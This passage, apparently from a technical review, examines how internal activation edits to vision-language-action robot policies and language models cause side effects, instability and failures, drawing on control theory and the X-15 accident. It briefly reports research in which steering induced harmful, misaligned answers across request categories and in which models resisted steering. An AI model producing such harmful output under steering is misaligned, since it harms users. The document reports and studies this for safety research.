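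If the next layer responds to an edit by adding λ times that edit, the result is (1 + λ) times the original edit. Patrawala and colleagues found that, among the strongest directions in a layer's output, λ clustered near −1, which cancels the edit, and near 0.5, which enlarges it by half. A steering vector that contains both kinds of direction will therefore change direction as it passes through the next layer, and the component the designer wanted may vanish while an incidental one grows.

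In other studies of language models, some edits had no lasting effect. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), changing SAE features had no effect on the output. The researchers suggest that later layers compensated, or that the model stored the same information in several places. Another steering method in the same study corrected 24% of the cases the model had missed, but made it miss 6% of those it had caught. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes models that detect they are going off track and correct themselves mid-answer while the steering is still on. The largest model tested showed this most strongly.

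*Every Ablation Is a Dose* gives evidence that, on a well-studied sentence-completion task, the opposing components behind such compensation are already active in the unedited model, rather than being triggered by the edit. If so, the effect of deleting a component includes whatever the components that opposed it now do unopposed.

An operator who sees no effect from an edit will raise its strength, but Patrawala and colleagues found that the opposing response starts to weaken once a layer's contribution has more than doubled. Beyond that point, the model may compensate for less of each further increase. This limit could explain why Jin and colleagues found a feature in the action expert that behaved more like a switch than a dial, but the link is a guess because the compensation experiments used text models.

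Grant and colleagues saw a similarly steep change when they blended live and recorded activations in π0.5. With only live activations, the robot completed its instructed task in 34 of 35 episodes. When recorded activations made up a quarter of the blend, it completed the instructed task in only 19 episodes and followed the recorded task in 4. When they made up half, it followed the recorded task in 34. The edit therefore disrupted the instructed task at a strength too low to produce the intended effect in most episodes, and a search for the weakest effective setting would have passed through that strength.

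An edit near the output meets little opposition because few layers remain to respond. This may be part of the reason that edits to an action expert do so much more than edits to the backbone. Overwriting the last layers can also disable a correction that the expert normally makes. As it turns noise into a movement, the expert checks its current position at each small step. With recorded activations in place, it blindly repeats the recorded change, x₁ − x₀, where x₀ was the noise at the start of the recorded run and x₁ the movement at the end. If the new run starts from different noise x₀′, it finishes at

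x₀′ + (x₁ − x₀) = x₁ + (x₀′ − x₀)

and the difference between the two noise samples goes straight into the command. In two simulated draws, this error had a size of 2.18 and 3.73, while the movement itself had a size of only 1.03. On the UR10e, the mismatch weakened the override and exaggerated the gripper's commands until the researchers reused the original noise. They did not make that correction in the large simulation study, so its trajectories include this error.

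### A small reconstruction error can stop the robot

Researchers usually judge an SAE by the size of e, the part of the activations it fails to reproduce. The robot's error is roughly J(h)e, which also depends on whether e lies in directions that affect movement. Even when an SAE captures 95% of the variance, e is about 22% as large as the normal variation in the activations, because variance is a squared quantity (√0.05 ≈ 0.22).

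Grant and colleagues inserted SAEs into running VLAs without changing any feature, so the network had to work from the SAE's reconstruction of its activations. In one variant, they averaged the 50 vectors that π0.5's action expert uses for its next 50 movements, then wrote the reconstruction of that average into all 50 positions. The reconstruction captured more than 95% of the variance, but the success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. Averaging had erased the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. They had trained this SAE to reproduce the average, so the variance score did not measure that loss.

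An SAE that processed each position separately kept success at 81.3%. The table compares the two variants across models. The reconstruction errors are for the SAEs that processed each position separately.

| Model | Reconstruction error | Success without SAE | Success, each position separately | Success, positions averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0.002 | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| X-VLA | 0.008 | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
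| GR00T N1.5 | 0.010 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |
| π0.5 | 0.018 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.072 | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |

X-VLA, another small VLA, lost almost half its success rate at a reconstruction error of 0.008, while OpenVLA-OFT lost much less at an error nine times as large. The averaging that ruined π0.5 suited X-VLA better. No threshold on reconstruction error would have separated the usable SAEs from the harmful ones.

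The original OpenVLA was even more fragile. SAEs that captured 87–96% of the variance in its activations reduced success to zero at every layer except the last. The model picks each part of a movement from 256 numbered bins. Grant and colleagues explain that a slight error can change the chosen bin, which then affects later choices in the same movement.

An edit can also change more than intended because of how it is written back. The tests above replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, which discards everything the SAE failed to capture. The alternative is to keep the original activation and add only the change made by the edit. In small tests of this method, the averaging SAE's success rate rose from 0% to 73.3% in OpenVLA-OFT, from 2.0% to 82.0% in GR00T and from 3.3% to 100% in X-VLA. The researchers report no such test for π0.5, so its fall to 3.3% shows only the effect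 of replacement. Anyone who uses replacement should first run the robot with the SAE in place and every feature unchanged, because otherwise a failure caused by the reconstruction will look like one caused by the edit.

### How common side effects are in language models

The most systematic count of side effects comes from a study of language models. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters toward each of 67 behaviors, such as thoroughness, initiative and refusal, at five strengths. They generated about 128,000 answers per model, using 96 prompts, and had another language model score every answer on all 67 behaviors from 1 to 4. They used only strengths at which the text remained coherent, so the side effects they counted were not simply the result of a broken model.

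In 33% to 50% of the pairs, steering one behavior reliably changed the other. Each steered behavior had about 22 to 33 side effects. A typical significant side effect changed the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points, whereas steering in a random direction changed it by only about 0.007. The effects were far from independent, since a single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers accounted for about 64% of their variation.

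Steering one behavior often affected a second behavior differently than steering the second affected the first. Where both effects were significant, they had opposite signs in 18–26% of pairs. In one model, steering toward thoroughness increased disclosure of uncertainty, but steering toward disclosure reduced thoroughness.

This undermines a common safety check, in which engineers compare two steering vectors and assume that one will leave the other's behavior alone if they point in different directions. The similarity of A to B equals the similarity of B to A, so it can't predict when A's effect on B and B's effect on A will have opposite signs. The best similarity measure that Ong and colleagues tried explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A vector's similarity to the model's refusal direction did not help predict how steering would affect refusal. Side effects can also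 reach well beyond the subject of the edit. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering with a vector derived from training on insecure code produced harmful answers in all 16 categories of request tested.

Ong and colleagues had more success with a forecast that treats pushing and reading as separate operations:

M̂ᵢⱼ = rⱼᵀ W vᵢ

The vector vᵢ steers toward behavior i, and rⱼ is a probe that detects behavior j in a later layer. The matrix W estimates how activations change between the two layers. The researchers fitted W and the probes to 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers. Swapping i and j changes the forecast, as it should. For the 10% of side effects predicted to be largest, the forecast had the correct sign in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign.

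The forecast is useful for deciding what to test first, but it can't replace the tests because it gets the sign wrong in at least one flagged case out of five. It was also worse at identifying the biggest side effects than a simple average of how strongly each behavior had responded to other edits. The scores depend on a language model's judgment. A second judging model agreed closely with the first, but human raters reproduced its ordering on only 4 of 15 headline behaviors.

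### Why a vector works on one input and fails on the next

Steering can work on average and still do nothing, or the opposite of what the designer wanted, on some inputs. Tan and colleagues reported this for language models in 2024. They found that some behaviors could not be steered and that steering vectors often failed when the wording of the prompt changed.

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for the cause by testing Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions, such as whether to take 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. For each of 250 questions, he subtracted the activations for one answer from those for the other, then averaged the differences to get the steering vector. He then counted how often adding this vector to the model's activations on new questions made the desired answer less likely.

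Steering was more reliable when the differences from individual examples pointed in similar directions. The steering vector is the average of these differences. If each difference has length 1 and the average cosine between pairs is c, then with many examples the steering vector has length √c, and its average cosine with the individual differences is also √c. With c = 0.25, the steering vector is half as long as each difference and typically points about 60 degrees away from it, so it fits no single example well.

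Steering was also more reliable when the activations for the two answers formed well-separated groups along the steering direction. Rewording the training prompts did not make steering reliable. Seven kinds of prompt produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviors. Braun concludes that a single straight direction is too simple to represent some behaviors.

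Both measures come from recordings that an engineer already needs to build the vector, so a robotics team could compute them before the arm moves. A low score would be a good reason to abandon a vector, but a high score would be weaker reassurance because the recordings cannot cover every scene the robot will encounter.

### What carries over from text to motion

The mechanisms probably carry over to VLAs, which contain the same kind of network. OpenVLA is built around Llama 2, and π0.5's backbone and action expert are both based on Google's Gemma models. Grant and colleagues observed unfamiliar activations, mixed functions and unequal sensitivity between layers directly in VLAs. The layer-by-layer corrections that Patrawala and colleagues found in some language models are less certain to occur in an action expert. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models showed none.

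Ong and colleagues' percentages do not carry over to a robot arm, because they depend on the list of behaviors tested, and a trade-off between long and short answers has no obvious equivalent in an arm. Side effects on movement should be easier to measure, since height, speed, gripper opening and clearance are physical quantities that don't require a language model to judge them. An engineer could steer toward each in turn and record the others. Geek+'s screening of features is a limited version of this.

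Motion also tolerates less error than text. A language model can often replace one word with another and still give a good answer. With a recording injected on the UR10e, the grasp failed when an object was only about a centimeter out of place. Grant and colleagues found that reversing features in π0.5's action expert and tripling their strength lowered its success rate by 84 percentage points, while the same setting lowered OpenVLA-OFT's by only 6 points. They attribute the weaker models' sensitivity partly to the precision needed for manipulation and partly to errors that build up over a sequence of movements.

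The least safe assumption is that an edited system will correct itself. A language model that resists steering can use its own faulty sentence as input when it generates the next one. A robot's next camera image provides equivalent information, but it helps only if the edited network still acts on what the image shows. In all 50 trials with a moved object, the arm reached for the old position even though the cameras were working and the object was in view.

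## Can an internal edit make a stable feedback loop unstable?

An internal edit can make a stable feedback loop unstable, even if the edit is not large. Stability depends on whether the command still responds to the robot's errors strongly and soon enough with the edit in place. A loop small enough to solve by hand shows why.

Suppose x is how far a balancing robot leans from upright, and u is the correction its controller commands. The plant follows

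x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t)

so without any correction the lean grows by 20% a step and the robot falls. The controller is a tiny network with two features, h₁ and h₂, that both measure the lean:

u = −0.6h₁ − 0.1h₂

Since both features equal x, the command is −0.7x and the next lean is 1.2x − 0.7x = 0.5x. The lean halves at every step, so the loop is stable.

### Adding, clamping and scaling in one small loop

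Adding a constant d to the command gives x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + d. The robot now comes to rest at x = 2d, where x = 0.5x + d. Any deviation from that point still halves at every step, so the robot leans permanently but doesn't fall. Something similar may have happened when Jin and colleagues tested a large added vector and the arm locked into a pose, which looks more like a moved resting point than an unstable loop.

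Clamping h₁ at 0 changes nothing while the robot stands upright, because h₁ is already 0 there, so a test that started from perfect balance would miss the fault. After any disturbance, the command is only −0.1x, and the lean follows x(t+1) = 1.1x(t), growing by 10% a step. A lean of 0.1 passes 1 after 25 steps, or about five seconds at OpenVLA's rate of roughly five commands a second. Clamping h₁ at some other value c moves the balance point to 6c, but deviations from it still grow by 10% a step.

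Replacing both features with a recording removes the feedback. Any difference between the present run and the recorded one then grows by 20% per step, the plant's own growth rate, so a difference of 0.1 exceeds 1 after 13 steps. Grant and colleagues' robot arm had lost much of its feedback this way when it kept reaching for an object's old position. The arm stayed upright because it was bolted to a table and didn't need its VLA for balance.

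Scaling h₁ by a factor s gives

x(t+1) = (1.1 − 0.6s)x(t)

The deviation shrinks only if the factor in brackets is between −1 and 1, so s must be between about 0.17 and 3.5. If s is smaller, the correction is too weak to stop the fall, and if it is larger, the controller overcorrects so much that the robot swings farther to the opposite side each time.

Delay narrows the stable range. If the controller uses the measurement from one step earlier, the lower limit stays the same but the upper limit drops from 3.5 to 1.5. Doubling h₁ therefore passes a test without delay, where it removes 90% of the lean in a single step, but fails a test with one step of delay. In that test the lean swings from side to side and grows by about 14% a step, because each correction is based on a lean that has since changed.

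In this example the command is a weighted sum of the features, so adding to a feature only adds a constant to the command. In a real network the later layers respond differently in different scenes, so an added vector changes the command by something like d + mx. The d moves the resting point and the m changes the gain, so the deviation is multiplied by 0.5 + m at each step. The loop becomes unstable if m exceeds 0.5 or falls below −1.5. Since m usually grows with the strength of the added vector, the vector can be harmless at low strength and destabilize the loop at high strength.

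### How much change a loop can take

Engineers use margins to describe how much a loop can change before it becomes unstable. The gain margin is how far the controller's gain can change. In the example, the loop stays stable if the whole command is multiplied by anything between 0.29 and 3.14. The delay margin is how much extra delay the loop can take. With the unedited controller, the loop stays stable with one extra step of delay, but with two, the lean oscillates with an amplitude that grows by about 6% per step.

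An internal edit can use up gain margin or delay margin without any visible change in behavior. With one step of delay, the loop remains stable when h₁ is scaled by 1.4, but a further 8% increase would make it unstable. A heavier payload or a worn joint could cause that increase. An edit that slows the network uses up delay margin even if the gain is unchanged, though this hardly matters for an edit as quick to compute as Buurmeijer and colleagues'.

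Nobody can solve a VLA and its robot by hand in this way. The usual substitute is a Lyapunov function, a quantity V that is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else and smaller after every step. If such a function exists, the deviation has to die out, whatever path it takes. For the balancing robot, V = x² works, because each step of the unedited loop multiplies V by 0.25. With h₁ clamped, each step multiplies V by 1.21, so the proof fails. (A barrier function, which some constraint layers use, is a related tool for showing that a system stays inside a permitted region.)

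A Lyapunov proof covers only the controller it was written for, and editing a network's activations changes the controller. An engineer with a proof for the original policy therefore has to check again that the Lyapunov function V decreases with the edit on, at every strength the operator is allowed to use.

Real robots also face continual disturbances, such as bumps and sensor noise, so a deviation never dies out completely. Input-to-state stability is the corresponding property: a bounded disturbance causes only a bounded deviation. If e is an unwanted addition to the command, the balancing robot satisfies

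|x(t)| ≤ 0.5ᵗ|x(0)| + 2 max|e|

The first term is the starting lean, which shrinks toward zero. The second is the largest total the disturbances can reach, since each one halves at every step and 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2.

### Why a limit on the edit may not limit the damage

This formula suggests a way to make an edit safe. Suppose the edit changes the activations by a vector δ, and the remaining layers can amplify a change by at most a factor L. The command then changes by

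|Δu| ≤ L‖δ‖

If we treat Δu as a disturbance, the edit can move the balancing robot at most 2L‖δ‖ from where it would otherwise have been. An engineer could choose an acceptable deviation and calculate the largest permitted edit from it.

The argument holds for a push of fixed size but fails for a clamp. Clamping h₁ at 0 changes it by −x, so the edit is as large as the lean. An edit to h₁ has L = 0.6, so the formula limits the largest lean to the starting lean plus 1.2 times the largest lean, which is true of any motion, including a fall. The factor of 2 came from a loop that halves every deviation, but the clamp removes six sevenths of the feedback that does the halving.

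A better test accounts for this dependence. If the edit is never larger than γ|x|, the balancing robot stays stable whenever 2Lγ is less than 1. Scaling h₁ by s gives γ = |s − 1|, so values of s from 0.17 to 1.83 pass the test. The lower limit is exact, but the upper limit is conservative, since the true limit without delay is 3.5. For the clamp, γ is 1 and 2Lγ is 1.2, so it correctly fails the test.

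For a real network, the harder problem is finding L, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz bound. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) shows how large this bound can get. It explains that finding the smallest valid bound is computationally hard, so researchers usually calculate a looser one by multiplying and adding the bounds of the separate components. This calculation assumes that every layer amplifies the change as much as it can, and that the change leaves each layer in the direction that the next layer amplifies most. A stack of 32 layers that could each at most double a change would have a bound of 2³², or about 4.3 billion, even if no change ever grew tenfold on actual inputs.

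Newhouse and colleagues trained language models of 145 million parameters while keeping this bound low. A model with a bound below 10 predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. With L that large, an edit would have to be smaller than 10⁻²⁶⁶ to guarantee that the command changes by less than 0.01. Rounding would erase an edit that small when the computer added it to a normal activation.

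The model stayed far from its worst case. Over a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 for the ordinary model. The bound of 10²⁶⁴ is therefore no evidence that the network is dangerous, but it is too large to help anyone choose a safe edit. It also covers the whole network from input to output. An edit passes only through the layers after it, so the bound for an edit near the output would be much smaller.

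Standard transformers are harder to bound, and may have no finite bound. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the bound for ordinary self-attention grows with the length of the sequence and the size of the input, so no single number covers every input. Self-attention has local bounds, which hold within some distance of a given input. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) derives a tighter local bound from how the model spreads its attention, and reports an improvement over earlier bounds in every layer of a large vision model on 5,000 images. But a robot's camera image changes at every step, and a strong edit may move the activations outside the region where the local bound holds.

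Small networks are more promising. Newhouse and colleagues trained an image classifier with a bound of 15.2. It was as accurate as a conventionally trained one with a bound of 7,618.8, and more robust to deliberately altered images. Both classified only about 45% of images correctly, so this is weak evidence about a robot that needs precise movements. A compact controller with a useful L is at least conceivable, but someone would have to train it for that purpose, which gives up part of the appeal of editing a finished network.

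### Limited actuators and edits that switch

So far, the balancing robot's corrections have had no size limit, but real motors saturate, meaning they reach a maximum force or speed. Suppose u must stay between -1 and 1. The plant adds 0.2x to the lean at each step, so once the lean exceeds 5, no controller can bring the robot back.

Adding a constant can therefore make the robot fall, even though it doesn't change the gain, because it uses up force that the controller needs for corrections. With d = 2 the robot rests at 4, only 1 short of the point of no return, so a bump that it would normally absorb can knock it over. With d = 3 it would rest at 6 if the motors had no limits, but they can't hold it there, so it falls.

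Saturation also means that switching an edit off too late won't prevent a failure. With h₁ clamped, a lean of 0.1 grows past the recovery limit of 5 after 42 steps. Releasing the clamp before then lets the original controller recover, although very slowly near the limit. Releasing it later returns the network to normal but doesn't stop the robot from falling.

Brief edits are safer in this example. The robot can still recover with h₁ clamped for seven of every eight steps, because seven steps of 10% growth roughly double the lean and one normal step halves it. This is consistent with Jin and colleagues' finding that deleting a feature for 10 steps did much less harm than deleting it for a whole rollout.

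But frequent switching can itself cause instability. For the balancing robot with one step of delay, the loop is stable if h₁ is always scaled by 0.2 or always scaled by 1.4. If the scaling instead repeats a cycle of two steps at 0.2 and three steps at 1.4, the lean can grow by about 5% per cycle. With a delay, the robot's future lean depends on its previous lean as well as its present one, and each setting lets some combinations of the two grow for a few steps before they shrink. This switching pattern repeatedly allows that growth but changes the setting before the shrinkage can offset it.

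Switching between the edited and unedited policies can make the loop unstable even if each policy is stable on its own. This risk matters for edits that turn on when an activation crosses a threshold, because the robot's own motion then determines when the switches happen. Engineers have two standard protections. They can require a minimum time between switches, long enough for temporary growth to die away, or they can find one Lyapunov function that decreases under both policies, which guarantees stability for any switching pattern.

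### Errors that compound

An edit that changes the command slightly at every step causes a bounded error in a stable loop but a growing error in an unstable one. While the balancing robot still halves its deviation at each step, a change of 0.01 per step makes it drift by at most 0.02. If h₁ is also clamped, the loop becomes unstable and the same changes compound to a lean of about 0.98 after 25 steps.

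Learned policies are especially vulnerable to such edits because their corrections are only as good as their demonstrations. If the balancing robot had learned to correct leans only up to 1, adding d = 0.6 would move its resting point to 1.2, where training had not established the −0.7x response. The edit would be safe under the original equation, but that equation describes the controller only within the range of leans it had learned to correct.

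*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies policies that learn only by copying an expert, in systems where disturbances die out exponentially whether the expert or nobody is in control. It proves that, even without an internal edit, the error of a smooth policy with no randomness can be exponentially larger during use than on the expert's recordings, as a function of the number of steps. This can happen because the learner doesn't know which plant it is controlling. Two plants may produce nearly the same recordings but need different corrections, and any policy that copies the recordings well destabilizes one of them.

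Simchowitz and colleagues found that when the plant may be unstable by itself, like the balancing robot, no method that learns only from expert recordings can avoid exponential error growth unless the recordings cover a sufficiently wide spread of states. A VLA trained on varied data is more likely to meet that condition than one fine-tuned on a hundred careful demonstrations of the same task.

Their simulations are also relevant to the design of current VLAs. Error built up badly in an ordinary policy trained by imitation, less in a diffusion policy, which generates movements from noise somewhat as π0.5 does, and less still when the diffusion policy executed four or eight actions at a time. Executing a chunk of actions without new sensor readings helps if the plant settles by itself. The balancing robot does not, so an unexpected bump would grow by a factor of 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, during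 a five-step chunk before the controller could respond.

These theorems concern errors in copying, and the study did not involve steering a network. Applying them to internal edits is an inference, based on the reasoning that an edit is another source of command error and pushes the robot toward states where the policy has had the least training in correcting its errors.

### Gains that changed in flight

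Aviation has a fatal example of a controller whose gains changed while it was running. The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that the US Air Force and NASA flew to the edge of space. Its control surfaces had almost no effect in the thin air at the top of a flight but a strong effect on the way down, so no single gain suited the whole flight. One of the three X-15s had the Honeywell MH-96, a "self-adaptive" control system that set its own gains.

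NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the system raised each gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, at the verge of instability, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation small. This worked well for most of the program. The aircraft handled better during re-entry than the two X-15s with fixed gains, and the designers didn't need to know its aerodynamics accurately in advance.

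The system's weakness was that it relied on a small, fast oscillation to detect when its gain was too high. On two flights, large, slow signals saturated the electronics and hid this oscillation, so the system kept raising the gain until the loop went unstable. The oscillation grew until the actuators reached their maximum speed, and then sustained itself. NASA traced one such incident to a fairly modest pitch command. Because the same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, the demands of pitch control used up their capacity and briefly left the aircraft uncontrollable in roll.

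On November 15, 1967, the X-15 with the adaptive control system made its 65th flight, with Major Michael Adams at the controls. A minute after launch, an electric motor in a wingtip experiment began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) puts the start of uncontrolled flight at 230,000 feet and close to five times the speed of sound. The aircraft went into a spin, and *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) gives a timeline in which it recovered after about half a minute. Seven seconds later the control system began to oscillate, driving the control surfaces to the ends of their travel at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. Within another 17 seconds the aircraft was breaking up, and Adams was killed.

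Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft, and that Adams could probably have prevented it by disengaging the adaptive system when he switched to manual control. They also blame untested experimental equipment, a confusing cockpit display and a ground crew that let the flight continue despite clear signs of malfunction. The adaptive gains were therefore a direct cause of the accident, but not the only one. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident to have killed crew aboard a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

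The comparison with steered networks is limited because the MH-96 changed a few known gains by a rule its designers understood, and they had tested it on a full simulator. An engineer who edits a VLA may not know which gains have changed. But an edit, like the MH-96, can leave a system working normally until a disturbance arrives, and saturation can then turn a bad gain into a sustained oscillation. Sixty-four earlier flights had not ruled this out. NASA did not abandon adaptive control. Its *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* describes an adaptive controller for the Space Launch System rocket that borrows from the X-15's.

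### Rohrs's counterexample

By the end of the 1970s, control theorists had proved that several kinds of adaptive controller were stable. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983), Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues showed that these proofs depended on conditions no physical system meets. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the basic structure of the plant and that there were no disturbances.

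The controllers in question compare the plant's output with that of an ideal model and keep adjusting their gains to reduce the error. In simplified form, a gain k changes at the rate

dk/dt = w e

where e is the error and w is a signal measured from the plant. Suppose a disturbance, such as electrical hum, puts the same oscillation into both, so that e = a sin ωt and w = c sin ωt. Their product is never negative and averages ac/2, so k climbs at that average rate for as long as the disturbance lasts. The gain isn't converging on anything. It keeps rising until it excites some fast motion of the plant that the designer left out of the model, and the loop goes unstable.

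Rohrs and colleagues simulated a controller designed for a plant with one simple response, but gave the plant an additional fast, heavily damped motion that the design left out. The target was a constant 2.0, with a disturbance of 0.5 sin 8t. The output appeared to settle into a small, steady oscillation while one of the gains drifted out of range, and then the system became unstable, so a short test would have missed the problem. A smaller disturbance only delays the failure. The time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so halving that disturbance makes the system last about four times as long.

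The 1983 report concluded that existing adaptive algorithms could not be used with confidence in practical designs. In the journal version, which has the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) limited this claim to the algorithms as the literature presented them, and recommended "safety nets" such as switching to a backup controller known to be stable. Karl Johan Åström, a leading figure in the field, wrote in a commentary printed with the paper that practical systems could monitor their input signals and stop adapting when the signals carried too little information.

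Later work made adaptive control more robust. Kaminer, Kitsios and colleagues used Rohrs's counterexample as a benchmark for a newer adaptive controller, which they also tested in flight on a small unmanned aircraft. But the thesis *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics* says that finding usable stability margins for adaptive systems remained an open problem long after the early 1980s, and it offers a solution for one class of linear plants.

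The counterexample applies to methods that adjust the strength of an edit according to the robot's measured error, since these add a second feedback loop around the first. If a shelf, for example, keeps the robot from reaching the requested height, a controller that accumulates the error will keep strengthening the edit until something stops it. A fixed steering vector can't drift in this way because its strength never changes.

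### Does a servo loop underneath prevent all this?

The balancing robot is a demanding example because it falls without constant correction. Most VLAs only set targets for a servo loop, which holds the arm in place even if the VLA crashes.

The arithmetic supports this objection. Suppose the servo loop turns the plant's factor of 1.2 into 0.8, so that deviations die out without the network's help. Clamping h₁ then leaves a factor of 0.7, and replacing both features with a recording leaves 0.8. Both factors are below 1, so neither edit can make the robot unstable by removing feedback. The objection also fits the experiments, in which most edited arms moved smoothly even when they did the wrong thing.

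Too much gain is still a problem, though. With a factor of 0.8 and one step of delay, the scaling of h₁ must stay below 1.5, as before. Even if a car's steering servo follows every waypoint accurately, an edit that makes the planner react twice as strongly to delayed measurements of lane error could make the waypoints swing from side to side, and the car would weave.

The protection is also weaker if the VLA commands displacements, such as "two centimeters down", instead of positions. The plant's factor is then about 1, so deviations neither grow nor shrink by themselves. The servo loop carries out each displacement accurately, including any bias the edit introduced. At five commands a second, an extra millimeter per command makes the position error grow by five millimeters a second, unless the VLA corrects it using the camera image.

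The servo loop stabilizes only what its sensors measure. In a robot arm, it controls the joints but has no information about the cup of coffee in the gripper or the half-built stack of blocks. Whether an internal edit can make a drone or a walking robot unstable depends on whether the network keeps the machine upright or only chooses where it goes, with a conventional controller handling balance.

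A stable arm can still be dangerous, since it can settle with its gripper on a hot stove and stay there. For a bench-top arm with good servos, an edit is more likely to send the arm smoothly to the wrong place than to make it unstable. Instability becomes the greater concern as the network takes over more of the fast corrections and as the machine becomes less able to stand still safely.

### What researchers have measured

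The main experiments on steered arms did not measure a stability margin, which is how much extra gain or delay an edited policy could take before it went unstable. Jin and colleagues came closest when they gradually weakened a feature and saw success collapse within a narrow range of settings. Their results show where the task fails, but it may fail well before the motion becomes unstable, or for reasons unrelated to stability.

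*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* attributes overcorrection and oscillation to fixed steering strengths, and reports that strong ones reduced task success to as little as 1.8%. Too much gain or delay would be expected to make an arm oscillate. However, the low success rate doesn't show that oscillation caused the failures, because an arm that moves smoothly to the wrong object also fails the task.

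Some papers on steering offer stability guarantees, but these may not cover the feedback loop with the physical system being controlled (the plant). Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, show that common steering methods for language models act like proportional controllers, which respond in proportion to the current error. They prove input-to-state stability for a suitable range of gains. Their analysis treats the network's layers as time steps and the gap between the present and desired activations as the error. The result therefore concerns whether an edit settles as it passes through the network. The analysis doesn't include a plant, so a command from a well-behaved forward pass can still arrive too late or push too hard.

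Making a rough measurement of a robot's stability margins would not be difficult. An engineer could run the edited policy twice in simulation, with the same random seed but starting positions a few millimeters apart, and record whether the gap between the runs shrinks or grows. Repeating the test with increasing delay, and with the commands scaled up and down, would give approximate margins for that scene and edit strength. Running the same tests on the unedited policy would show how much the edit had reduced those margins.

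## Can feedback or mathematical bounds keep an internal edit under control?

Feedback can stop an internal edit from ruining a robot's task, but in the most detailed test so far it did so largely by steering the model very little. Mathematical bounds for large models cover numbers inside the network, while proofs about the machine's motion exist only for much smaller controllers.

### Adjusting the strength while the robot moves

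A fixed edit has the same strength whether the arm is too low or already too high. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* introduces CTRL-STEER, a system that measures the arm's height or speed at every step and adjusts the edit accordingly. The edit clamps ten OpenVLA neurons at a value α.

In the simpler version, a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, a standard industrial regulator, sets α. If e is the gap between the target and the measurement, then

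αₜ = 4eₜ + 0.5(e₀ + e₁ + … + eₜ) + (eₜ − eₜ₋₁)

The first term responds to the current gap. The second keeps growing while a gap persists, so it can overcome a steady bias in the policy. The third weakens the edit when the gap is closing quickly, which reduces overshoot. The researchers keep α between 0 and 20.

In the other version, a small policy trained by reinforcement learning chooses a separate value for each neuron. Its inputs are the neurons' activations, the latest change in them, its own previous edit and how much of the episode has passed. The reward combines height or speed with a bonus for completing the task. The researchers trained a separate policy for each task, starting from the PID controller's settings. Average success in the speed test was 76% with those starting settings and 71% with random ones.

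They compared both versions with fixed values of α, using 20 rollouts on each of 40 LIBERO tasks. The table averages the results over the four task suites.

| Edit | Mean height, height test | Success, height test | Mean speed, speed test | Success, speed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 cm | 71.4% | 14.2 cm/s | 71.4% |
| Fixed, α = 5 | 79.1 cm | 70.8% | 14.4 cm/s | 71.6% |
| Fixed, α = 10 | 79.0 cm | 71.3% | 14.1 cm/s | 57.9% |
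| Fixed, α = 20 | 75.6 cm | 27.4% | 12.3 cm/s | 1.8% |
| PID | 79.1 cm | 71.0% | 14.3 cm/s | 72.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.7 cm | 73.9% | 14.2 cm/s | 76.1% |

The researchers intended the edit to raise the arm, but at a fixed strength of 20 the mean height fell by 1 to 11 cm in all four suites, partly because the steered arm often failed to grasp the first object and so never lifted it. In other runs the edit raised the arm too much. In one, the arm carried a mug so high that it hit the top of the microwave it was supposed to put the mug in.

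The speed edit was also erratic. At strength 20, it lowered the mean speed in two of the four suites, but it made the arm's fast movements faster in all four, and in some runs the arm knocked over nearby objects.

### Regulated edits that barely steer

Both regulators kept the success rate near or above the unsteered rate, but they hardly changed the behavior they were supposed to control. The PID version moved the mean height by less than half a centimeter in every suite. The learned version changed it by less than a centimeter in three suites and lowered it by 2.8 cm in the fourth. Mean speed stayed at about 14 cm/s, although the PID controller's target was 30 cm/s. The success rate may have held up because the edits did so little.

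The regulators look better than they are when compared with a fixed strength of 20. A fixed strength of 5 gave a slightly higher mean speed than either regulator, with normal task success. In the height test, a fixed strength of 10 did as well as the PID controller. On these tasks, an engineer could have avoided most of the damage by choosing a lower fixed strength.

The researchers argue that mean height is a poor measure because the arm must come down to grasp things. They prefer to add up how far the arm is above a threshold height over the whole run. But that total grows with the length of the run, so an arm that fails and keeps moving can score well. In their test of X-VLA, another VLA, a fixed strength of 20 almost quadrupled the total even though it lowered both the mean height and the height that the arm exceeded 5% of the time.

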